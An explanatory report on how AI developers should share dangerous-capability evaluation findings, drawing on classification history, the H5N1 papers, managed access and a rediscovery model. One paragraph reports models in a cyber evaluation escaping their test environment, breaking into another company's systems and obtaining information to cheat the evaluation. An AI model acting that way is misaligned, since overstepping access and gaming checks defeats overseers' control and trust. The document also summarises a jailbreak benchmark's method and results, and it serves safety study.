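# Who should be told when an AI system shows a dangerous capability: need-to-know limits and timely warning

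## What a dangerous-capability finding is and what need-to-know means

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon or attack a computer network. AI developers run these tests on their most capable models, usually before release, and sometimes find that a model has such a capability. Somebody must then decide who should be told. Telling few people makes misuse less likely, because a record of how a model caused harm in a laboratory can serve as instructions for causing it elsewhere. But it also leaves banks, software makers and health agencies unprepared for a danger that others may soon discover. Governments have faced the same choice over military secrets since at least the Second World War. They usually apply the need-to-know rule, under which information goes only to the people or bodies whose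 task requires it.

### Evaluations and who runs them

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model is able to do, from evaluations of whether it is inclined to use that ability to do harm. The paper is concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dangerous capabilities it lists include exploiting software flaws, acquiring weapons, manipulating people, and spreading copies of itself beyond the developer's control. It advises developers to assume that somebody will misuse the model when they judge how dangerous it is. A perfectly obedient model can therefore be judged dangerous, because it may obey someone who wants to do harm.

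*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a skill as dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. A high test score alone does not establish this. A tester has to name the harm and who would attempt it, then compare what they could do with the model against what they could do with existing tools. A state laboratory and a lone amateur start with very different abilities, so the same model can matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to the other.

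Two biology results that Musheno cites show how much a finding depends on the choice of task. In one study, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage bench work. Neither result shows what later models can do. Someone who heard only of the first result would think the danger greater than the two together suggest, and might miss it altogether after hearing only of the second.

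Developers do much of the testing themselves. Their staff know how the model works and have deeper access to it than outsiders who use a programming interface. Outside researchers and auditors also test models. Before the wider release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, ARC Evals, then the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, tested whether those models could spread copies of themselves. Governments now run tests too. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete unaided had been doubling every few months.

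Evidence of a dangerous capability sometimes emerges by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The evaluators had not set out to learn whether the models could break into an outside company.

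### One finding, from test to report

In an invented case, a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur take over the controllers that run the pumps in small waterworks. Its testers recruit forty people with basic programming skills and give each of them a copy of the controller to attack in a sealed laboratory. Half have the model and half have an ordinary internet connection. After two days, eleven of the twenty people with the model have taken over the device, compared with one of the twenty without it. The transcripts show that the model helped by finding a flaw in the controller's software that the manufacturer does not know about. The testers note that an intruder at a real waterworks would first have to get onto the controller's network.

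They write this up in a sixty-page report with the prompts, transcripts, attack code, scores and the caveat. The head of safety summarizes it in two pages for the company's leadership and concludes that the model has crossed the company's threshold for cyber risk. A government institute repeats the test and gets nine successes out of twenty. Three months later the company releases the model with extra safeguards. In its public safety report, it includes one sentence about the finding, stating that the model gives novices substantial help in attacking industrial equipment.

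The finding is what the evaluation showed, together with the methods, test items and model outputs behind it. It includes both the sixty pages and the one sentence, and some parts would help an attacker far more than others. Nobody in this story has yet told the manufacturer, which could fix the flaw, or the waterworks, which could disconnect their controllers from the network in an afternoon.

### Holding back the finding and holding back the model

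The developer in the example can restrict the finding and the model separately. If it publishes the finding and withholds the model, the manufacturer can start on a repair, but anyone with a comparable model learns where to aim it. If it sells the model and keeps the finding secret, customers may stumble on the same flaw, and the waterworks will have had no warning. Withholding both gains some time but leaves the flaw unrepaired, and someone may find it with another developer's model next month.

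The two restrictions also call for different tools. A developer protects a model with computer security, filters on what it will answer and checks on who may use it, and protects a finding with rules about documents and conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic used both kinds in late 2026, after using unreleased models to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography and reporting them to the US government. They restricted access to the findings inside the companies and also tightened security around their most capable models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*.

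When testers train a model specially to bring out a dangerous skill, the model is hard to separate from the finding, because it has the skill that the finding describes. Shevlane and colleagues counted such models among the hazardous products of evaluation, along with results, test datasets and the techniques for drawing a capability out.

### How true information can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the general problem. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information that may cause harm, or enable someone to cause it, spreads or could spread. The definition excludes false information, though that can also do damage. Three of the many types he describes are relevant to AI findings.

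A data hazard comes from specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In the waterworks case, the hazardous data is the attack code.

An idea hazard can do harm without such detail. The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs, and a demonstration that it works is even more useful because it shows others that the effort will be worthwhile. Shevlane and colleagues applied this concern to AI, citing a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. The parallel weakens as a capability becomes common knowledge. After the Hugging Face break-in, people would learn little from hearing only that AI models can find and exploit unknown software flaws.

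An attention hazard can remain even when every fact involved is already public. Somebody who wants to do damage has many options and must search for a good one, so pointing to an especially promising target shortens the search. The single sentence about industrial equipment in the invented safety report might do that. Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden thing is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it.

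Bostrom catalogued these harms but expressly declined to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowing. Calling a finding an information hazard therefore gives a reason for care, but does not by itself justify withholding it.

### Need-to-know

Governments managed such hazards long before anyone named them. In September 1942 the Office of War Information, a US wartime agency, issued a regulation on secret papers. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, treats it as the forerunner of the later presidential orders on classification. Under the regulation, only people whose official duties required classified information could have it, and office or position alone gave no right to it. According to the memorandum issued with it, some documents that should have been secret were circulating too freely, while officials were stamping harmless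 ones as secret.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, applied the need-to-know principle unusually strictly. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, divided knowledge into compartments. Workers learned only what they needed for their own jobs and, by the Nuclear Museum's account, could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors. The scientists resisted, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on weekly meetings where they could talk across the compartments, because he thought they could not solve the hard problems otherwise. In a June 1943 memorandum, which the historian Alex Wellerstein reproduces, Oppenheimer sought a compromise between Groves's rule and the open exchange that most of the scientists wanted.

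According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, the project's leaders also kept it secret from Congress because they feared that lawmakers would cut the money or force a public debate. Germany probably could not have stopped the project even if it had known about it. When a congressman threatened in February 1945 to attack the budget unless he was told the secret, the Secretary of War refused, and the congressman backed down. Whoever decides what others need to know can also use the rule to avoid being questioned. Strict secrecy did not prevent leaks, either. Aftergood (2014), who writes on government secrecy, notes that the project became the template for later secret programmes even though it gave rise to more than 1,500 leak investigations.

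The formal definition comes from the White House's *EO 13526*, an executive order that President Obama signed in December 2009. NIST's *need-to-know*, an entry in a US government glossary of security terms, repeats it. Under that definition, a person has a need-to-know only once the executive branch has decided that they must see a particular piece of classified information to do or help with lawful, authorised government work. People who want the information do not make that decision themselves. Because each decision covers particular information, access to one secret does not give access to others.

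The order made an exception for emergencies. To meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, an agency head could disclose classified information to people who would not otherwise qualify to receive it. The agency had to share as little as possible with as few people as possible, and the information stayed classified afterwards. The exception helps only if the official who holds the secret recognises the emergency and knows whom to tell.

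The order applied to information that the US government owned, produced or controlled. A company's test results do not fall under it just because they are dangerous. When an AI developer limits a finding to those who need to know, it uses the government's phrase for its own rule, and its managers decide what counts as a need.

### The criticism after September 2001

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the United States, found that the need-to-know principle itself is flawed because it assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need the information. In January 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, held information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the later hijackers. Other agencies could have obtained it by asking, but none did. In other cases, agencies shared information only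 within a closed channel, or the rules barred them from giving it to someone who asked.

The Commission put much of the blame on incentives. Officials risked criminal, civil or administrative penalties for sharing too much, but no penalty for sharing too little. The Commission wanted a "need-to-share" culture instead. It proposed that report writers separate information from the sources and methods behind it, and begin with the version that could be shared most widely while still being meaningful. Readers who needed more could request it, and the system would log who had looked at what.

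It is debatable how far the Commission's argument applies to AI findings. The Commission was writing about agencies of one government and scattered clues that became valuable when combined. An AI finding can be dangerous on its own, and the people who could use it to protect themselves may work for private firms in a dozen countries, beyond the reach of any one government's secrecy rules. This makes sharing it widely riskier. The Commission also acknowledged that spies remained a real threat. Its point about the difficulty of knowing in advance who will need information applies better to AI. The developer in the invented case may have no list of the waterworks that use the controller, and a waterworks cannot ask about a test it has never heard of.

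### Who could receive a finding

A developer that cannot foresee every need can still go through the kinds of recipient and consider what each would do with the finding.

- Its own staff could repeat the test, build safeguards and decide whether to release the model, though every additional reader is one more person who might leak.
- Outside evaluators could check whether the developer tested properly and drew the right conclusion, and could look for the same capability in other companies' models.
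- Rival developers could examine their own models for the same danger, or could decide that they are falling behind and, as Shevlane and colleagues feared, cut corners on safety to catch up.
- Governments could warn those at risk, organise a response or restrict the model, and could also put the finding to use in their own weapons or espionage programmes.
- Defenders, meaning any person or organisation able to reduce the harm, could repair the flaw, disconnect the vulnerable equipment or stock the medicine.
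- The public could take precautions and press companies and lawmakers to act, but whatever reaches the public reaches attackers as well.

A recipient of a finding may also not be free to share it. In December 2026, the NSA announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, then said that his firm had been briefed but could not yet give all the details, as quoted in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

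## Which parts of a finding help attackers and which parts warn

The sixty-page report in the waterworks example includes attack code that a criminal could use the same day. It also includes a success rate, which would give him almost no help in attacking a pump. A developer that wants to warn people without helping attackers can split such a report and decide separately who receives each part. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that drug companies already do something similar when they publish trial protocols and data on side effects but keep the manufacturing route to themselves. The same division works for much of what evaluators learn about AI models, but not when the evidence of a danger would also serve as instructions for causing it.

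### The layers of a finding

A finding has about seven parts. The headline is the statement that a model has a capability or has crossed a threshold, and the score is the number behind it. The test design covers who took part, what they had to do and what the testers compared them with. The elicitation method is how the testers drew the capability out of the model, whether by careful prompting, extra tools or further training. The test items are the questions or tasks, and the model outputs are its responses. Operational detail is information that would help someone reproduce the harm, such as a working exploit.

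The table sorts the waterworks finding into these layers. A decision-maker here is anyone who must decide whether to release the model, restrict it or protect equipment against it. The ratings are the author's judgement, and several might differ for another capability.

| Layer | In the waterworks case | Use to an attacker | Use to a decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | The model gives novices substantial help in attacking industrial equipment | Low, but high if nobody knew it was possible | High |
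| Score | 11 of 20 people succeeded with the model, 1 of 20 without it | Low, but medium if it shows which model to choose | High |
| Test design | Basic programming skills, two days, direct access to the controller | Low | High |
| Elicitation method | The prompts and tools that led the model to the flaw | High | Medium |
| Test items | The controller and the tasks the testers set | Medium | Low |
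| Model outputs | Transcripts of the model's help | High | Low |
| Operational detail | The software flaw and the attack code | Very high | Low for an executive or regulator, essential for the manufacturer |

The test design deserves its high rating because a regulator who heard only "eleven out of twenty" would not know that the participants, unlike a real intruder, started with access to the controller. That caveat would not help an attacker.

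The elicitation method is riskier to share because, as Shevlane and colleagues warned, a bad actor could use it to draw the same capability out of a similar model. They urged particular caution over techniques that had taken creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. Sharing a prompt that anyone would quickly think to try gives attackers little help.

Someone with a large set of hard questions about weapons and the correct answers could use it to teach a model by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on that material. Evaluators also have a reason unrelated to weapons to hide test items. If a developer trains a model on the questions, deliberately or because the training data happened to include them, good results no longer show how the model will behave elsewhere. Shevlane and colleagues compared deliberate training of this kind to the Volkswagen emissions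 scandal and suggested that evaluators keep some tests private.

Even the headline and score can help a well-funded attacker. Shevlane and colleagues feared that results that demonstrate a new offensive technology could attract investment in weapons programmes, hacking or the digital repression of citizens. A lone amateur has no budget to redirect and would gain more from a transcript.

In the waterworks case, warning and attack information overlap in two places. The manufacturer cannot repair the flaw without knowing where it is, and that knowledge is most of what an attacker needs. The waterworks can manage with just the make of the controller and the advice to take it off the network. But attackers who learn the make know which product to examine. If the warning omits the make, each operator has to guess whether the warning applies to its plant.

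### Matching the layers to recipients

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes this kind of sorting for tests of biological capability. The Forum is an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, and it based the proposal on discussions among experts. The proposal's middle tier includes threat models, which describe who might cause harm and by what steps.

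| Tier | What it contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | The research question and scientific field, an outline of the methods, participants' expertise, the models tested, example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks | Anyone |
| 2. Trusted networks | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and an outline of how testers enhanced the model | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators |
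| 3. Private | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets | Those who need the information to make decisions, such as the developer, the evaluator and national security bodies |

The Forum lists eighteen categories of information and marks eight whose tier may depend on the result. For example, a public report should normally name the models tested, but not one with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Information about a specific weakness can reach more people once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as twelve months. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

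Some experts wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders need to check such a claim, and the evidence for it is less likely to help anyone do harm. This makes sense case by case, but the public would get more evidence for reassuring claims than for alarming ones. Readers might also learn to treat an unusually thin report as bad news, in which case withholding the details would reveal part of the finding.

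Many of the experts wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing (elicitation), but too few did for the Forum to put this in the public tier. It suggested that developers could instead publish how many hours they had spent on elicitation, or their general approach, such as giving the model tools. That would help readers interpret a low score, which could mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers barely tried.

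The Forum would share information more widely only when it was highly confident that doing so would cause no harm, whereas Canada's government treats sharing as the default. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible and to think carefully about each thing they hold back. At a minimum, they should state what they wanted to learn, how they measured it, which model and settings they tested, how uncertain the results are and whether they have a conflict of interest.

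The department names three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold:

- datasets with dangerous contents, such as questions and answers about making weapons or conducting cyberattacks
- lessons from attacks on a model's safeguards that would help malicious users
- test questions that could end up in the training data of later models

It also suggests what to publish instead. Evaluators can explain how they built and checked a dangerous dataset, describe its contents in general terms and perhaps invent harmless examples. When they test a model's safeguards, they should consider what a reader could infer from the published description. They may also have to withhold a large share of their test questions to keep them out of training data, though evaluators still disagree about how much.

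The department distinguishes the public from trusted bodies, such as governments and evaluation networks, and from the developer, who may need full details of a weakness to repair it. This is close to the Forum's scheme, and the two would probably agree about a working exploit. They would be more likely to disagree about a detailed test method that nobody could show to be either safe or dangerous. The Canadian default favours publishing it, while the Forum's favours keeping it within a trusted network. This may be partly because the Forum was writing only about biology and the department about AI evaluations in general.

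Neither scheme clearly includes hospitals or waterworks. Both give examples of trusted recipients rather than complete lists, but most of the examples are organisations that build, test or oversee AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop, reports that some participants wanted a more flexible approach, in which the level of detail would depend on each recipient's security clearance or legal role and different audiences could receive different threat models. A water regulator could then learn how an attack on pumps might unfold without receiving anything about pathogens.

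*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four options for how much to publish about an outside review of a developer: nothing, only the fact that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. A summary would give the main findings, the evaluators' access, the limitations and the recommendations, without detailed evidence. It would also take less work than a full report to check for sensitive material.

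### When a score is sensitive

Scores seem to be among the safest parts of a finding to publish, but a decision by MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, shows an exception. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) reported how well eight AI models resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers gave the models 24 harmful requests in each of eleven categories, including violent crime and indiscriminate weapons, first directly and then disguised by known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% when the requests were disguised.

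MLCommons published an overall grade for each model and pooled the results for each category of harm across all eight models. Readers could so learn that jailbreaks were especially effective at drawing out unsafe answers about weapons, but not which model gave the most. That comparison would be useful to a company choosing a model for a sensitive job and to someone looking for help with a weapon. All eight models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so their developers could not fix every copy after publication.

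MLCommons treated each decision to publish results as irreversible and considered the worst harm that could realistically follow. It expects never to publish anything more detailed than the pooled results for indiscriminate weapons. Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny, but MLCommons expects to publish results for individual models in future because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

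The immediate reason for withholding these scores was doubt about their accuracy. A member organisation had proposed publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error, and MLCommons adopted that condition for all categories but could not yet meet it. The automated system that judged the responses made too many mistakes, and 24 starting requests per category was a small sample. An inaccurate ranking could harm the reputation of a relatively safe model and send customers to a worse one. MLCommons also withheld the attack prompts and code, but kept the full evidence for authorised auditors and researchers.

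### When the details are also the warning: the H5N1 papers

In 2011 biologists had to make the same kind of separation under public pressure. Two research teams with US government funding, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread between people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. Until then nobody had known whether the virus could become able to spread easily among mammals.

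The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee of experts, whether the journals should publish them. The board unanimously recommended publishing the main conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The government promised to find a secure way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, both journals agreed in principle to cut the details from the papers if the government found such a way.

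This plan would have given the public the main result and a limited group the operational detail. In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including researchers, officials and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read both the full and the shortened papers under strict security. Their report, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), concluded that shortening the papers was not workable.

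The details that could help an attacker were also useful for monitoring. Both papers identified mutations associated with the virus's new ability to spread. Laboratories that monitored bird flu could look for those mutations in samples from infected animals, and someone who wanted to start a pandemic could try to reproduce them. If the papers had reported only that such a virus was possible, laboratories would have had reason to worry but would not have known what to look for.

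The people who needed the details were also numerous and scattered across many countries. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, choose an organisation to control access, send the information securely and keep the recipients from leaking it. The WHO group saw no way to set this up in time. It also doubted that cutting the details would keep them secret, because the teams had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

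At the end of March the NSABB met again and reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after further clarification. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. Both teams had revised their papers and presented data the board had not seen. The majority now believed that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. The board still opposed publishing any information that would allow someone to build such a virus.

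The majority also saw more benefit in publication than before. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing about particular mutations could improve monitoring and help officials choose vaccines. Members also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that mattered to their health, which could damage the cooperation that pandemic preparation depended on.

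The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would soon directly help someone misuse the research. They also doubted that defenders could make much use of it, because existing monitoring could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. In their view, concentrating on the laboratory mutations might distract scientists from others that were more likely to arise in nature. If they were right about monitoring, the details were less useful as a warning than the majority thought.

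The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* reports that scientists had already found each of the mutations in Fouchier's study separately in wild viruses. This favours the majority, because the mutations might combine naturally and secrecy could not prevent that. But the Service also noted that no accepted method existed for calculating the probabilities on either side, so analysts could reach different and equally valid conclusions.

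The reversal left the problem of access unsolved. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, was avoiding the difficult policy questions. The NIH denied this and said work on a secure way to share sensitive science was continuing, according to *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, published by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota research centre that Osterholm directs. The board's majority and minority agreed that such a system was needed. Federal policy offered little between secrecy and openness, because the government barred publication of the basic research it funded only when it classified the results. The full papers appeared in May and June 2012.

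### When a third party can hold the details: protein design

More than a decade later, Microsoft researchers found a danger whose details were easier to separate from the warning. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order could produce something harmful. Working only on computers, the researchers used AI protein design tools to rewrite toxic proteins so that they might still work but the software would not recognise them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, their paper in *Science*, reports that existing software could not reliably detect the redesigned versions.

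The team kept the work confidential for about two years. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the project began in late 2023 and involved outside partners. Together they developed updates to the screening software that greatly improved detection, and DNA companies around the world received the updates, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. The paper appeared after the repair, on 2 October 2025, so publishing its main finding could warn governments and scientists about the weakness when attackers had less opportunity to exploit it.

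Some of the data remained sensitive, and other scientists might need it to check the results or improve the software further. Microsoft arranged for a third party, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to take applications from researchers and vet them before giving them access. This answers two of the questions the WHO group raised in 2012, about who would control access and how they would decide who qualified. Microsoft also does not have to judge applicants itself, which matters if one is a critic or works for a competitor.

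Microsoft's team had an easier problem than the flu researchers. DNA companies and the makers of their software most needed the details, and the team could identify them and approach them in private. Those companies could also reduce the danger by updating a program. Laboratories monitoring bird flu had no comparable fix, and they needed the information while the virus was still changing in the wild.

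Withholding the data has limits. The researchers used open-source design tools, so a skilled person who read the paper could try to repeat the work without applying for access. The WHO group raised a similar objection, that experts could fill in the missing parts of the flu papers. Managed access is probably better at stopping people who could use finished designs but could not produce them. A DNA company that failed to install the update would also remain exposed.

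Vetting can also delay legitimate users. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that access depend on a tool's risk and that security not come at the expense of fair access. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how a similar proposal for biological data would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Its author suspects that the proposed rules would have restricted much of the early research on the virus, including data on how mutations helped it escape antibodies. Vaccine developers in early 2020 could not have waited several weeks for approval, as a researcher checking a published protein study can.

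## How to weigh secrecy against warning time

Telling more people about a finding can speed up the repair, but it also makes a leak more likely. A developer will rarely know the size of either effect, though a rough guess can rule out some bad plans. Defenders can prevent the harm if they finish the repair within the warning time, which runs from when they learn of the danger to when attackers can use it.

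### A simple model

Suppose that attackers can get hold of a finding in two ways. Someone may reach it independently (rediscovery), or a recipient may leak it by selling it, talking carelessly or letting a spy copy it. Let λ (the Greek letter lambda) be the monthly rate of rediscovery, n the number of recipients and p the monthly rate at which each one leaks. Attackers then obtain the finding at a monthly rate of λ + np. If defenders need T months to fix the problem, the chance that attackers get there first is:

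1 − exp(−(λ + np)T)

Here (λ + np)T is the expected number of leaks and rediscoveries before the repair is complete, and exp(−(λ + np)T) is the chance that there are none. The formula assumes that the rates stay constant and that leaks and rediscoveries happen independently. Its form and the numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real finding.

Suppose a controller used by thousands of plants has a flaw. One plant may be able to disconnect its controllers in an afternoon, but T is the time until nearly all the plants are safe. Suppose also that this would take 36 months if only 20 people were told, 12 months with 200 people, including the manufacturer's engineers and the largest operators, and 9 months with 2,000. Each recipient has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in any month (p = 0.0001). The table shows the chance that attackers learn of the flaw before nearly all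 the plants are safe, both when rediscovery is slow (about 1% a month) and when it is fast (about 5%).

| Recipients (n) | Months to fix (T) | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 | 35% | 85% |
| 200 | 12 | 30% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 9 | 85% | 89% |

For 20 recipients and slow rediscovery, λ + np is 0.01 + 0.002, or 0.012. Over 36 months that comes to 0.432, so the risk is 1 − exp(−0.432), or about 0.35. Most of this risk comes from rediscovery, because 20 people would leak only about once in 40 years, so tighter security around them would achieve little. Telling 200 people makes leaks ten times as frequent but cuts the repair time to a third, and the two changes nearly cancel out.

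When rediscovery is fast, the small circle is risky because it gives attackers three years to find the flaw themselves. Expanding it to 200 people reduces the risk from 85% to 57%. Expanding it again to 2,000 is a mistake at either rate of rediscovery, because a group that size leaks about once every five months and the extra people save only three months of work.

The circle of 200 has the lowest risk of the three at both rediscovery rates. If the rate were below about 0.7% a month, the circle of 20 would have the lowest risk.

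The developer could also split the finding, giving the details to 20 people and telling everyone at risk only what to do, such as disconnecting the controller and running the pumps by hand. If that advice cuts T to 12 months, the chance that attackers get the details before defenders fix the problem falls to about 13% with slow rediscovery and 46% with fast. This approach combines the small circle's low leak rate with the speed of wider sharing. Almost all the remaining risk comes from rediscovery, so only a faster fix would reduce it much further.

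### How often others find the same flaw

The best evidence for λ comes from software flaws that people found before AI models could do much of the searching. Two studies from 2017 reached different estimates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the US research institute RAND, examined 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. A private research group had collected them between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the median year, 0.87% over 90 days, and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

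Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 2,600 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two separate parties reported it to the software's developers. This happened to 12.7% of the flaws, and among the three larger programs the rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL's rate was only 3.5%, but that meant two flaws out of 57, and its records were patchy, with only one of the two teams that found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other credited.

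These are corrected figures. In their July 2017 version, Herr and colleagues trusted labels in Chrome's database that marked some reports as duplicates. Many of those came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. After checking by hand, they lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points, which did not change their conclusions.

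The remaining gap between the studies probably reflects what each one counted. Ablon and Bogart believed their collection resembled a sophisticated state's arsenal, and such flaws may be harder to find than those reported to software companies. They also counted only flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on whether the US government should disclose the flaws it holds, noted that critics of secrecy worry more about adversaries who find the same flaws and keep quiet. Neither study could measure those discoveries directly. Herr and colleagues also stopped seeing duplicates once a repair was public, because people then had little reason to report the flaw again. They thought their figures were probably too low.

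The estimates differ enough to change which circle does better in the model. A yearly rate of 5.76% is about 0.5% a month, and at that rate the circle of 20 does slightly better than the circle of 200 (22% against 26%). The browser and Android figures imply between 1% and 2% a month, at which the larger circle does better. The RAND report also estimates that an exploit's flaw stays undisclosed for 6.9 years on average, which at a constant rate means about 1.2% a month. The larger circle then does better (32% against 40%). The two RAND estimates use different subsets of the collection.

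The studies also differ on whether rediscovery happens at a steady rate. Ablon and Bogart chose a constant-rate model for their survival estimates because it fit the data. But Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Repairs may explain part of this, since rediscoveries were no longer counted once a flaw was fixed. If the clustering is real, a developer that spends the first month deciding whom to tell runs a greater risk of rediscovery than the constant-rate model suggests. Attackers could also use a rediscovery quickly, since the median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days in the RAND data.

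AI could raise these rediscovery rates because many people use the same few models. Herr and colleagues noted that when a testing tool is widely available, malicious groups are more likely to use it too. Ablon and Bogart suggested that even deeply buried flaws could turn up repeatedly if researchers searched in the same way. OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate discoveries of cryptographic weaknesses fit this pattern, though one case cannot establish a rate. The model's higher value of 5% a month means a 45% chance of rediscovery within a year, about twice the Android figure. The 5% value is a guess at how AI might affect rediscovery, whereas 1% a month has some support in the older data.

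### How far behind open-weight models are

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model may also ask when an open-weight model will have it too. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag is longer for hacking skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the leading open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the hacking scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

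All the repair times in the model are longer than that. If attackers found the flaw as soon as open-weight models caught up, even the nine-month repair would come too late.

But the lag in capability is only a rough guide to when others will rediscover a flaw. The estimates compare general scores across many tasks, and a particular skill may reach open-weight models sooner or later than the average. Two models with the same score may also find different flaws. Once a model is capable enough, somebody must still point it at the right system, give it suitable tools and enough computing time, and recognise what it has found. These steps could delay rediscovery well beyond the lag. Rediscovery could also come sooner, because a government laboratory or rival developer may already have a closed model that is capable enough.

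The length of the lag is uncertain. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It also warned that the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the testers may have run the open models through outside hosting companies that made them perform worse. If hosting explains only part of the difference, defenders have more time than the public scores suggest.

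A formula with a constant rate also represents a lag poorly. The danger might stay low for several months and then rise sharply when someone releases a capable open-weight model. In that case, finishing a repair just before the release is worth much more than finishing it just after.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats all recipients alike, but a small waterworks with no security staff may be much more likely to leak the finding than an engineer at the manufacturer, who does much more to shorten the repair. A developer should ask what each additional recipient would contribute. Twenty well-chosen recipients might achieve most of what 200 could, but with poor choices even a group that small might include someone who sells the finding.

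It also assumes that a warning doesn't help attackers, but naming the make of controller could speed up rediscovery. In the slow case, issuing the warning would be less risky than letting 20 people work in silence for three years unless it raised the chance of rediscovery from 1% to about 3.4% a month. Naming the faulty function in the software might raise it that much, though a vague hint might not.

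Defenders may also ignore a warning that comes without evidence. A plant manager asked to run pumps by hand for months will want to know why, and the developer cannot say much without giving away the finding. If too few plants act, the repair still takes 36 months and the warning has helped only the attackers. Some defenders might believe a warning from a regulator or a government agency that had seen the details.

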